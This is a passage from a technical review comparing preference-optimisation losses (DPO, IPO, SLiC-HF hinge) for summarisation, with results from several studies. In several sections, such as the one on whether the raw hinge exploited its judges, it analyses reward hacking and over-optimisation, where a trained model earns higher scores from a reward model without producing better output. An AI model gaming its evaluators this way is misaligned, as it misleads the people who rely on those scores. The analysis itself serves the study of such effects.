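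The procedure always keeps the candidate with the highest reward. If that reward is 2 and β is 0.5, the usual setting, the procedure keeps a candidate with a reward of 1.5 about 37% of the time, one with a reward of 1 about 14% of the time and one with a reward of 0 about 2% of the time.

A very large β keeps every candidate, which gives ordinary samples from the SFT model. As β approaches 0, the procedure keeps only the candidates with the highest rewards. Some other papers, including Meta's Llama 2 paper, call this "rejection sampling", although it relies much more on the reward model. When Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, the ranker's win rate was highest at 0.5, so always taking the top candidates was not best.

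The match with the ideal model is exact only with an unlimited number of candidates. That model is "ideal" only relative to the ranker, so any bias in the ranker affects both which summaries enter the pairs and how they are labelled.

#### Results on TL;DR

Three judges compared the trained models' summaries with the reference texts. The first was the ranker that had labelled the sampled pairs. The second was a larger "gold" reward model, based on PaLM 2-S and trained on the same human comparisons. It matched human labels on 76.1% of held-out pairs, compared with 73.2% for the ranker. The third was PaLM 2-L, a general-purpose model prompted with examples. It made each comparison eight times, with the order of the summaries reversed in half of them.

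| Pairs | Loss | Ranker | Gold reward model | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Logistic (DPO) | 84.35% | 76.09% | 67.72% |
| Direct | Raw hinge | 86.92% | 79.76% | 60.54% |
| Direct | Normalised hinge | 83.93% | 76.43% | 66.63% |
| SFT samples | Logistic (DPO) | 88.63% | 78.14% | 69.02% |
| SFT samples | Raw hinge | 90.15% | 80.19% | 67.34% |
| SFT samples | Normalised hinge | 88.04% | 76.57% | 68.46% |
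| Rejection sampling | Logistic (DPO) | 92.37% | 82.22% | 71.86% |
| Rejection sampling | Raw hinge | 93.36% | 84.40% | 69.26% |
| Rejection sampling | Normalised hinge | 92.80% | 83.45% | 70.84% |

The logistic loss and the normalised hinge score similarly throughout. DPO leads by about 1 point or less with the prompted judge, while the normalised hinge sometimes scores higher with the gold reward model. Some of this difference is noise, since Liu and colleagues report what appears to be the same DPO run twice, with identical scores from the ranker but scores of 69.0% and 68.5% from the prompted judge.

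The source of the pairs generally matters more than the loss. The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst results when only one of the two changes. Each range runs from the smallest gap to the largest.

| Judge | Changing only the loss | Changing only the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker | 1.0 to 3.0 | 6.4 to 8.9 |
| Gold reward model | 2.2 to 3.7 | 4.6 to 7.0 |
| Prompted judge | 1.7 to 7.2 | 4.1 to 8.7 |

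With the prompted judge, the two effects overlap, but the largest gap in each column involves the raw hinge on direct pairs. Apart from that setting, changing the loss shifts the judge's score by at most 2.6 points.

The two sources of pairs differ in size and label consistency, as well as in who wrote the summaries. There are about 93,000 direct pairs and about 468,000 sampled pairs, four for each of 117,000 posts. The sampled pairs have more consistent labels because one ranker labelled them all. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

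Rejection sampling has another advantage over ordinary sampling because it chooses its eight summaries from 64 candidates. With DPO's loss, a full tournament over 64 ordinary samples scored 71.1% with the prompted judge, less than a point below rejection sampling. Drawing more candidates and favouring the good ones may therefore account for most of the gain, whatever the exact formula for choosing them. But rejection sampling needed only four training pairs per post, compared with 63 for the tournament.

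Two baselines used no rejected summaries. Fine-tuning on the single best sample reached 53.8% with the prompted judge, and fine-tuning on every sample above a reward threshold reached 34.4%. Both scored well below all nine settings, which supports Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that the rejected summaries contribute a lot.

### Did the raw hinge exploit its judges?

For every source of pairs, the raw hinge scores highest with the ranker and the gold reward model and lowest with the prompted judge. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model gets higher scores from a trained judge without writing better summaries.

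The same pattern appeared on news articles. Liu and colleagues started from the Reddit SFT model and trained it for CNN/DailyMail without using any of that dataset's reference summaries. In the direct setting they used the Reddit comparisons, and in the other two they sampled summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and labelled them with the Reddit ranker. The table gives win rates against the reference highlights.

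| Pairs | Judge | Logistic (DPO) | Raw hinge | Normalised hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ranker | 61.31% | 64.18% | 60.04% |
| Direct | Prompted | 37.36% | 33.63% | 33.91% |
| SFT samples | Ranker | 62.72% | 67.16% | 61.77% |
| SFT samples | Prompted | 38.63% | 33.21% | 40.63% |
| Rejection sampling | Ranker | 69.38% | 71.62% | 69.82% |
| Rejection sampling | Prompted | 39.71% | 35.46% | 42.18% |

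The raw hinge again scores highest with the ranker and lowest with the prompted judge every time, although on direct pairs it is almost level with the normalised hinge. This reversal appears in all six comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Reward hacking is a natural explanation when the ranker labels the training pairs, because the model can learn the ranker's mistakes. It fits the direct pairs less well, even though the reversal is largest there, because people labelled those pairs and the ranker was used only to choose which checkpoint to keep. The gold reward model, which was not used in training, also scored the raw hinge higher.

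A more likely explanation for the direct pairs is that the ranker, the gold reward model and the summariser all learned the same bias from the same human comparisons. If the labels slightly favour longer summaries, for example, a loss that exaggerates this preference would produce summaries that the ranker and the gold reward model both score highly. PaLM 2-L would be less likely to reward the extra length, because the examples in its prompt praise concise summaries. Length is a plausible cause because the summaries also kept getting longer when Zhao and colleagues trained SLiC-HF on direct pairs. But Liu and colleagues report no average lengths, so their results cannot confirm it.

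The raw hinge has problems beyond inflated scores from its judges. On a dialogue dataset with direct pairs, all three judges ranked it last. The prompted judge gave it 15.7%, compared with 24.0% for DPO and 22.9% for the normalised hinge.

### Was the test fair to SLiC-HF?

Liu and colleagues used a γ of 0.05 for all three losses, which gives the raw hinge a margin of 20, compared with 1 in SLiC-HF. If the preferred response starts 2 points behind, it has to gain 22 points on the other response before the raw hinge loss reaches zero, compared with 3 points in SLiC-HF.

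With rejection sampling, they tested γ at 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, which correspond to margins of 200, 20 and 2, and 0.05 worked best. This reasonably supports using 0.05 on sampled pairs, but the smallest margin tested is still twice SLiC-HF's, and the sweep did not cover direct pairs.

Liu and colleagues also dropped the supervised term, which they had tested only with SFT samples. So no test on direct pairs, the setting where the raw hinge did worst, supports either departure from SLiC-HF.

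A comparison with the original SLiC-HF results suggests that the changes had some effect. Both studies used a 770-million-parameter T5 summariser and an 11-billion-parameter T5 ranker, and the ranker's accuracy was the same in both.

| Pairs | SLiC-HF, margin 1, supervised term | Raw hinge, margin 20, no supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 82.92% | 86.92% |
| SFT samples | 86.21% | 90.15% |

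The win rate judged by the ranker is about four points higher with the larger margin and no supervised term. Differences in decoding or other training settings could explain this, but so could the larger margin, if it pushed the model further towards summaries that the ranker scores highly. Zhao and colleagues did not use a prompted judge, so these studies can't show whether the original SLiC-HF would have scored as low with one.

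The 60.54% result is therefore good evidence against training on direct pairs with a raw margin of 20 and no supervised term, but much weaker evidence against SLiC-HF as Zhao and colleagues designed it.

### What human raters preferred

Liu and colleagues also hired 47 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task showed a post and three summaries, from models trained with the same loss on pairs from different sources. Three raters per task scored each summary from 1 to 5 and chose the best.

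| Loss | Pairs | Chosen as best | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Direct | 21% | 3.84 |
| Logistic (DPO) | SFT samples | 10% | 3.74 |
| Logistic (DPO) | Rejection sampling | 48% | 4.02 |
| Normalised hinge | Direct | 21% | 3.80 |
| Normalised hinge | SFT samples | 11% | 3.68 |
| Normalised hinge | Rejection sampling | 46% | 3.97 |

DPO and the normalised hinge have almost equal average scores, differing by no more than 0.06. This comparison is indirect because the raters never saw summaries from the two losses side by side. The study did not include the raw hinge, so no human judgement supports or contradicts the claim of reward hacking.

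The raters clearly preferred rejection sampling, as the automatic judges had. But they ranked SFT samples behind direct pairs, while all three automatic judges had ranked them ahead for both losses. The three-way choice may partly explain this. Models trained on SFT samples and on rejection samples probably write similar summaries, and if those from the rejection-sample model are usually a little better, raters will rarely pick the SFT-sample model's as their favourite. This would not explain why SFT samples also scored about 0.1 lower on average. On the dialogue dataset, raters did prefer SFT samples to direct pairs, as the automatic judges had.

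Moving DPO from direct pairs to SFT samples added 4 points with the ranker and 1 point with the prompted judge, but readers liked the results slightly less. Small gains on automatic measures may therefore not mean that readers prefer the results.

The source of the pairs also mattered less for a larger summariser. With an 11-billion-parameter model and DPO's loss, the prompted judge gave 85.0% for direct pairs, 85.7% for SFT samples and 86.0% for rejection sampling. On direct pairs, the larger model scored 17 points higher than the smaller one, a far bigger gain than any change of loss or pairs had brought the smaller model. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the loss comparison at this size.

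### Giving each loss its own β

Comparing losses at only one setting can favour the loss that suits that setting. Tang and colleagues avoided this in their 2024 work on the general family of losses by training with a wide range of β values. They tested the logistic loss, the squared loss, the normalised hinge and three others from the classification literature: exponential, truncated squared and Savage, which was designed to handle mislabelled data. Their "SLiC" is the normalised hinge without a supervised term.

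Tang and colleagues first ran an experiment in a synthetic setting where the true preferences were known. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the TL;DR comparisons and treated its preferences as the true ones. They used this "golden" model to relabel all the training pairs and later to evaluate the results. They compared every result with a strong summariser that had been trained directly against the golden model. They ran each loss for 20,000 steps at two learning rates and tested the model being trained every 2,000 steps.

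For all the losses, the win rate first rose as the model moved away from the SFT model, measured by KL divergence, and then fell. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence, but they needed different values of β:

| Loss | β with the best results | KL divergence when β is large |
|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO), truncated squared | About 1 | Lowest |
| Normalised hinge (SLiC) | About 10 | In between |
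| Logistic (DPO), exponential, Savage | About 10 | Highest |

This mostly agrees with their theory, in which a loss whose gradient reaches zero or changes sign regularises more strongly than one whose gradient only shrinks. The hinge loss is a partial exception, because the theory groups it with the squared losses but it needed about the same β as DPO. When β was small, the choice of loss made little difference to the KL divergence.

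Label errors could not have caused the fall after the peak, because the same model produced the training labels and the final verdicts. The likely cause is that a fixed set of pairs provides little information about the unfamiliar summaries a model starts to write once it has moved far from the SFT model. With the logistic loss, a β of 0.01 easily led to a large KL divergence and poor summaries, while a β of 100 kept the model too close to the SFT model to improve much.

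Tang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the original human labels. A prompted PaLM 2 model compared each system's summaries with those from the SFT model on 2,000 examples. The losses again reached similar peak win rates, this time with β between 0.1 and 1, and win rates dropped quickly at higher values. In head-to-head comparisons with β at 0.1, the losses mostly performed about equally well.

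The best β was thus roughly ten times smaller with human labels than with golden ones. For the normalised hinge, this means a margin of about 0.1 in one case and between 1 and 10 in the other. Liu and colleagues used 20 on the same task. A value that works well in one study is evidently a poor guide to what will work in another, even with the same loss and dataset.

### Over-optimisation in three model sizes

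In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues studied the same rise and fall with human labels and GPT-4 as the judge. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR pairs, using DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge with seven values of β. DPO and the normalised hinge performed about equally well, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same β and lost less quality. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that the squared loss regularises most strongly.

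Model size again made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference model and started to get worse almost immediately. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no over-optimisation.

The researchers fitted a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for ordinary reward models. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the win rate is approximately

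d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. The formula rises to a peak at log d = a/b − 1 and then falls. It fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself, although a quadratic in d worked nearly as well. The good fit suggests that training directly on pairs and training against a reward model have similar limits, even though the first method has no separate reward model to exploit.

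They also checked whether the training figures could show when to stop. For DPO and the normalised hinge, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both ranking and summarising. Someone choosing between these losses therefore has to judge actual summaries, because a lower loss or a more accurate ranking does not reliably indicate better ones.

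Each win rate in this study comes from 256 posts, so sampling error alone is about 6 points in either direction for a result near 50%. DPO and the normalised hinge could therefore differ modestly despite their tie. In the Cal-DPO experiments by Xiao and colleagues with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the normalised hinge was two to three points behind DPO.

### A tuned comparison with newer models

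In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR with eight losses, none of them a hinge loss. For each loss they tried at least six values of β and, in most cases, four learning rates. They used GPT-4o to compare the models' summaries of 500 posts with the reference texts.

Four of the losses are pairwise and depend only on the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs' scores. The other four are pointwise and push each output's score up or down separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues count Cal-DPO as pointwise because it sets separate targets for the two outputs. ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) is a pointwise relative of ORPO. NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) and APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimization) score each output against the reference model.

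| Loss | Type | Best β | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model only | – | – | 35.6% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 0.05 | 91.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 0.005 | 91.4% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 0.5 | 91.6% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 0.5 | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 0.001 | 92.6% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 0.0001 | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 0.00003 | 91.4% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 0.001 | 87.2% |

With 500 posts, the 95% confidence interval around a win rate of 91% is about 2.5 points either way, so the top seven losses are indistinguishable. Cal-DPO leads DPO by only 0.2 points here, less than in the earlier Pythia experiments. IPO needed a smaller β than DPO, as it did in the work by Tang and colleagues.

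Tuning made far more difference than the choice of loss. ASFT and ORPO originally had no β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Adding β and tuning it raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. Without tuning, ASFT would have looked like a failure, though its real deficit is about 4 points. Tuning this carefully takes a lot of compute, and the study's experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

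The losses may also look alike because TL;DR has become too easy. When nearly every system beats the reference texts nine times out of ten, there is little room for a better loss to score higher. The researchers did find differences on a harder task, training Llama 3.1 8B on chat responses. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the pairwise losses had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% and the pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use up some of the model's capacity by moving all the scores for a prompt up or down together. They think this hurts performance mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On an easy task such as TL;DR, the model has more than enough capacity, and on one that is very hard for it, it has too little to make these shifts at all, so both types perform similarly.

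Both versions of the hinge are pairwise, so these results give no reason to expect them to do badly. But the study does not test them, and recent work typically leaves them out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes SLiC-HF as the first modern method of its kind and says that it "did not catch on", for a mix of reasons that are hard to separate. DPO became the usual baseline instead, after models such as Zephyr-β and Llama 3 Instruct adopted it or a variant. The normalised hinge has at least been compared fairly with DPO, with a separate sweep of β for each loss. None of these studies makes an equally fair comparison for the raw hinge on direct pairs, with both its margin and its supervised term tuned.

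## Comparisons when the model generates new pairs during training

In offline training, the pairs stay the same while the model moves away from the text they contain. In online training, the model writes new pairs as it changes. Each update has three steps:

1. Sample two summaries of each document in a batch from the current model.
2. Have a labeller compare them. This is usually a trained preference model or a prompted language model.
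3. Compute a preference loss on the pairs and update the model, then start again with new documents.

The model's weights affect both which two summaries it samples and the likelihoods it assigns to them. The update accounts only for the likelihoods and treats the pair as if it came from a fixed dataset, so the loss formulas and gradients are the same as in offline training.

SLiC-HF's sampled-and-ranked pairs resemble the first pass through this loop. In all the online experiments below, "SLiC" means the normalised hinge loss without a supervised term. None of these experiments tested SLiC-HF's raw hinge loss.

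### Using the labeller's confidence

A preference model gives a probability p that summary y is better than summary y′. Calandriello and colleagues use this probability to weight the loss in both directions instead of declaring a winner:

L = p × ℓ(y, y′) + (1 − p) × ℓ(y′, y)

Here ℓ(y, y′) is the loss with y as the preferred summary. If p is 0.7, ℓ(y, y′) gets 70% of the weight and ℓ(y′, y) gets 30%. With the normalised hinge, the two gradients partly cancel until ρ reaches the margin, leaving 2p − 1, or 40%, of the usual gradient. A pair with p = 0.5 has no effect, whereas a hard label would give it the full gradient in an almost arbitrary direction.

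Beyond the margin, only the reversed loss is still active, and it pulls ρ back, so the hinge is no longer flat there. Soft labels also limit how far DPO increases ρ, as disagreement between raters does, unless the preference model is completely certain. This removes much of the theoretical difference between DPO and IPO on near-certain pairs, although DPO still moves ρ further than IPO does on them.

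### IPO, DPO and the hinge on news articles

Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of the three losses using a 770-million-parameter T5 summariser. They fine-tuned it on Reddit TL;DR summaries and trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 of the TL;DR comparisons. For online training, they switched to XSum articles. They then used PaLM 2 to compare the models' summaries of other XSum articles.

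The baseline was RLHF with a policy-gradient method. The other methods were Nash-MD-PG, an existing game-theoretic method, and IPO-MD, a variant of IPO that uses Nash-MD-PG's sampling method. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the row's method won against the column's method. Each figure is the average over nine pairings of training runs, three runs per method, with 2,000 articles per pairing. Standard deviations are in brackets.

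| | IPO-MD | DPO | Normalised hinge | Nash-MD-PG | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 51.5 (2.4) | 60.8 (3.8) | 60.8 (2.5) | 62.1 (3.0) | 79.1 (1.2) |
| IPO-MD | – | 60.0 (2.8) | 59.4 (2.0) | 60.8 (2.6) | 77.8 (0.4) |
| DPO | – | – | 49.3 (4.0) | 52.0 (4.1) | 72.7 (2.0) |
| Normalised hinge | – | – | – | 52.1 (2.9) | 72.8 (1.0) |
| Nash-MD-PG | – | – | – | – | 72.9 (2.0) |

IPO and IPO-MD perform about equally well, and clearly better than the other methods. DPO and the normalised hinge loss also perform about as well as each other, as they usually do in offline training.

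#### How fair was the tuning?

For each loss, the researchers tried five values of the regularisation strength τ, from 0.1 to 10, and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps for 30,000 steps. They kept the τ and checkpoint that did best against the policy-gradient model. The next table shows the best τ for each loss and the value of ρ at which the loss on a single pair would be lowest with that τ.

| Loss | Best τ | ρ if p = 0.7 | ρ if p = 0.9 | ρ if p = 0.99 |
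|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| DPO | 5 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Normalised hinge | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The target a loss sets for a single pair is a poor guide to which loss does better. DPO and the hinge loss tied despite having quite different targets, while IPO won 61% of its comparisons with DPO even though their targets are similar except on near-certain pairs. IPO's more limited target on those pairs may have helped it, however.

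The hinge's best τ was the largest value in the sweep, so an even larger value (a margin below 0.1) might have worked better. The best τ values for IPO and DPO were both inside the range. The 60.8% result may therefore overstate IPO's advantage over the hinge.

The policy-gradient baseline was tuned less than the other methods. The researchers chose its τ from six values after 10,000 steps, while the other methods could use any checkpoint up to step 30,000. The baseline also was not PPO, so its much worse results are weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

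The judge may also have biased the results. PaLM 2 helped select the checkpoints and then made the final comparisons, although on different articles. PaLM 2 was simply told to pick the better summary. A similarly simple prompt led GPT-4 to favour long summaries in the first DPO experiments, and the win rates here are not adjusted for length.

#### Online and offline versions

In an appendix, Calandriello and colleagues compare online and offline training for DPO and IPO, but not for the hinge loss. The online versions did much better. The researchers say the setting strongly favours online training, because the SFT model could already write good summaries, so training had good samples from the start. The online models also trained on XSum articles, while the human comparisons were about Reddit posts.

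The online results agree with theory on regularisation. IPO and DPO behaved similarly when τ was small, but IPO's win rate fell much faster as τ grew. IPO also needed more steps to reach its best result when regularisation was stronger.

### Online IPO as a game

There is a theoretical reason why IPO might benefit more than DPO from online training. If μ is the fixed source of the pairs, the ideal model for offline IPO is

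P(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) × exp(p(y beats μ) / τ)

where ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. Online, the model itself is the source of the pairs, so P takes the place of μ:

P(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) × exp(p(y beats P) / τ)

Calandriello and colleagues show that a model satisfying this condition is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Each player chooses a model and earns its probability of winning a comparison, minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference model, plus τ times its opponent's divergence. The average update in online IPO points in the same direction as the self-play update, which trains a model to beat a copy of itself.

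Suppose there are three styles of summary, where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The reference model uses each style a third of the time, but 80% of the summaries in the dataset are in style B and 10% are in each of the others. With τ = 0.1, the ideal model for offline IPO uses style A 97% of the time, because A beats B. That model would lose almost every comparison with one that always used C. At online IPO's equilibrium, the model uses each style a third of the time, and no other model can beat it more than half the time.

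DPO has no such connection to the game. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the ideal RLHF model is a solution for DPO both online and offline. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that when Bradley-Terry does not hold, DPO's optimum generally has no explicit formula, unlike IPO's. Calandriello and colleagues do not analyse the hinge loss this way.

They suggest that IPO did well because it came closer to a Nash equilibrium. But their own results show that aiming for an equilibrium is not enough, since Nash-MD-PG also aims for one and did no better than DPO or the hinge loss.

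Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD both sample from a mixture of the current model and the reference model, combining their log-probabilities for each token with a weight of β on the reference model. Nash-MD-PG uses the mixture only for the opposing summary, while IPO-MD uses it for both. With the same β and τ, the two methods have the same theoretical solution, but IPO-MD won 60.8% of their comparisons. The researchers note that IPO's loss changes the likelihoods of both summaries in a pair, while Nash-MD-PG changes only one, which can make Nash-MD-PG's updates noisier.

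The mixture made little difference, as IPO-MD worked best with β = 0.125 but only matched ordinary online IPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another mixture, which combines samples from the current model with uniformly chosen ones and makes DPO converge faster.

### What human raters thought of online training

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used human raters to compare online and offline training for all three losses. They trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest PaLM 2 model in the study, on TL;DR posts. The offline versions learned from the existing human comparisons. For the online versions, the much larger PaLM 2-L compared two new summaries in both orders at each step. Three raters then scored each of the trained models' summaries from 1 to 5.

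| Loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Normalised hinge | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

Online training beat offline training by a wide margin with every loss. The online models' scores differed by at most 0.11, compared with up to 0.53 for the offline models. IPO had the lowest score offline and gained the most from online training, but it did not overtake DPO or the hinge loss.

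These comparisons were probably small, since the percentages match whole-number counts out of 91 for DPO, 54 for IPO and 63 for the hinge loss. Samples of that size are large enough to show that online training won, but too small to rank the three online models.

Automatic evaluation with Gemini Pro gave similar results for DPO. Offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving and took the lead after about 4,000.

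#### A hinge that never bends

Guo and colleagues set β to 0.1 for DPO, 1 for IPO and 0.002 for the hinge, based on preliminary experiments. A β of 0.002 gives the hinge a margin of 500. With two 40-token summaries, ρ would have to grow by an average of 12.5 per token position before the loss reached zero. The model would never reach that margin in practice, so the loss was effectively linear.

The margin therefore provided no regularisation, and only the low learning rate and the stopping point limited how far the model moved. On fixed pairs, a linear loss keeps pushing the same summaries apart just as strongly throughout training. The choice of margin may therefore explain part of the large gap between online and offline training, and a hinge loss with a smaller margin could do better offline.

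#### Fresh pairs or a better labeller?

The experiment changed the labeller as well as the source of the pairs. The offline models learned from human choices and the online ones from PaLM 2-L's. When Guo and colleagues used smaller labellers for online DPO, much of its advantage disappeared. The table gives online DPO's win rates, as judged by Gemini Pro.

| Labeller for online DPO | Against SFT model | Against offline DPO |
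|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

Human raters gave online DPO a score of 3.41 when PaLM 2-XS labelled the pairs, close to offline DPO's 3.46. Generating new pairs during training therefore did not guarantee better summaries than training on human comparisons, and large gains also required a strong labeller.

Online DPO also wrote significantly longer summaries. Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length and found that, at the same length, raters still scored online DPO's summaries higher than those from offline DPO and two reinforcement learning baselines. They did not include IPO or the hinge loss in this comparison.

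He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, argue that online AI preferences lose information because each label shows only which response was preferred. Their method uses a reward score from the labelling model to weight ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It beat online training on AI preferences in evaluations with GPT-4-Turbo and on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark.

### What causes the gap

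In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in labels. As in their offline comparison of losses, a golden preference model relabelled the TL;DR comparisons and judged the results. The offline models trained on the relabelled pairs. The researchers also used these pairs to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which labelled new samples for the online models. Both versions used IPO's loss, so the results do not show whether the gap is the same for DPO or the hinge.

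Online training still reached a higher peak win rate than offline training, and it usually produced better summaries at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. It did so even though the researchers tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths offline but only one configuration online.

The result is surprising because both methods started with the same preference information. The researchers tested five possible explanations. The table gives the results for summarisation.

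| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data covers more kinds of summary | Save all the online pairs, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement |
| Offline pairs contain poor summaries | Train offline on pairs written by the final online model | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| A separate preference model is a better classifier | Compare accuracy with summary quality | The preference model was more accurate, but a model's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
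| Pairwise losses suit offline training badly | Fine-tune on the better summary in each pair instead | The gap remained |
| The summarisers are too small | Increase the summariser to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

In the shuffling test, training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduced the online run exactly. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but fully random order gave much worse results. The pairs are useful when they resemble what the model currently writes, so a pair from late in the online run is of little use to a model that has just started training.

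This also explains why better summaries did not help. The final online model wrote good summaries, but they were unlike the SFT model's, and offline training worked better when at least one summary in each pair came from the SFT model or something close to it. This result supports using SLiC-HF's sampled-and-ranked pairs rather than pairs from other models. The original TL;DR pairs did fairly well here only because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the SFT model on both summaries in each pair, so the summaries already resembled its output. SLiC-HF's direct pairs did not have this advantage.

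The classification results were almost the reverse of the win rates. Offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the relabelled pairs correctly, while online models stayed at or below about 50% but wrote better summaries. When the researchers used the log-ratio difference as the score, no model ranked its own samples significantly better than chance. Online IPO improved the model's summaries but did not enable it to rank them reliably, which was the aim of calibration in the 2022 version of SLiC.

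*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason why fresh pairs help. It analyses online DPO under the Bradley-Terry model, using a simplified class of language models. If the initial model rarely produces an ideal summary, offline learning needs many pairs to get much useful evidence. Online learning can shift the model towards better summaries after one batch, so the next batch contains more informative pairs. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 100 times as many pairs offline in the worst case, but only about twice as many online.

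In their experiments, online DPO beat offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round. Their theory assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. The order of the pairs does not affect that minimum, so the theory cannot explain why shuffling hurt performance so much in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. That effect probably comes from gradient descent.

### Moving the reference model

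Online training usually keeps the SFT model as the reference model throughout, even when the current model writes very different summaries. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the version of the model that generated the current pairs, so the reference is updated with each new set.

The experiment used Gemma-2B on TL;DR, with β = 0.1 for all three losses. Every version trained on the same number of pairs, and the offline pairs came from the SFT model. The same reward model labelled all the pairs, so the experiment separates the effect of fresh pairs from that of better labels. The table shows win rates against the reference texts, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The SFT model's win rate was 38.8%.

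| Loss | Offline | Online, fixed reference model | Online, moving reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.0% (2.4) | 77.2% (0.4) | 89.5% (1.4) |
| IPO | 68.5% (5.3) | 83.7% (0.6) | 88.6% (1.7) |
| Normalised hinge | 74.0% (0.3) | 82.6% (0.9) | 89.3% (0.7) |

The paper's main table gives 90.1% for the hinge loss with a moving reference model, but the three runs in the appendix average 89.3%. This report uses the appendix average.

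Training on newly generated pairs added 5 points for DPO, 9 for the hinge loss and 15 for IPO. As in the human evaluation by Guo and colleagues, IPO started lowest and gained most. Updating the reference model added another 5 to 12 points and almost eliminated the differences between the losses.

Those differences disappear because the reference model in the last column changes at every step, so it is the same as the current model when the loss is computed. The log-ratio difference ρ is then zero for every pair, and DPO weights each pair's gradient by β/2, the hinge by β and IPO by 1/β. The three gradients point in the same direction and differ only by a constant factor, which an optimiser such as Adam largely removes. The equivalence is only approximate in Xu and colleagues' experiments, because they train five small sets of added weights and merge them, but the three losses are still nearly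 the same method.

Moving the reference model also removes the pull back towards the SFT model. Each step starts where the previous one ended, and nothing in the loss limits the total distance from the SFT model. Training with a single set of added weights deteriorated quickly, so the researchers needed five. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so some of the extra 5 to 12 points could come from exploiting its errors. Ruling this out would require human ratings.

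Updating the reference model less often may be more practical. With DPO, Xu and colleagues collected half the pairs from the SFT model and half from the partly trained model, which then became the reference. This raised the win rate from 72.0% to 80.2%, above that of fully online DPO with a fixed reference model. Human labellers could label the pairs in two batches, but labelling a new batch at every step would be impractical.

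The quality of the reference model does not explain the improvement. Online DPO with a fixed reference model that had already reached a 91.5% win rate still did worse than DPO with a moving reference model.

### Does IPO really have an advantage online?

IPO's clear lead in the XSum experiment seems to conflict with the offline results, where the losses performed about equally well once each had a suitable β. IPO does not have the same lead in the other online experiments. The table compares the three studies, each with a fixed reference model. The brackets give IPO's target for ρ, DPO's β and the hinge's margin.

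| Study | Measure | IPO | DPO | Normalised hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calandriello and colleagues | PaLM 2 win rate against policy gradient | 79.1% (0.5) | 72.7% (5) | 72.8% (0.1) |
| Guo and colleagues | Human quality score | 3.84 (0.5) | 3.95 (0.1) | 3.85 (500) |
| Xu and colleagues | Reward model's win rate against reference texts | 83.7% (5) | 77.2% (0.1) | 82.6% (10) |

IPO leads the hinge loss by only about a point in the BPO experiments and does not lead in human ratings. DPO's low score in Xu and colleagues' experiments may be due to tuning, since a β of 0.1 regularises DPO less than it does the other two losses. The hinge loss's margin ranges from 0.1 to 500 across these studies, so they tested very different versions of the same loss.

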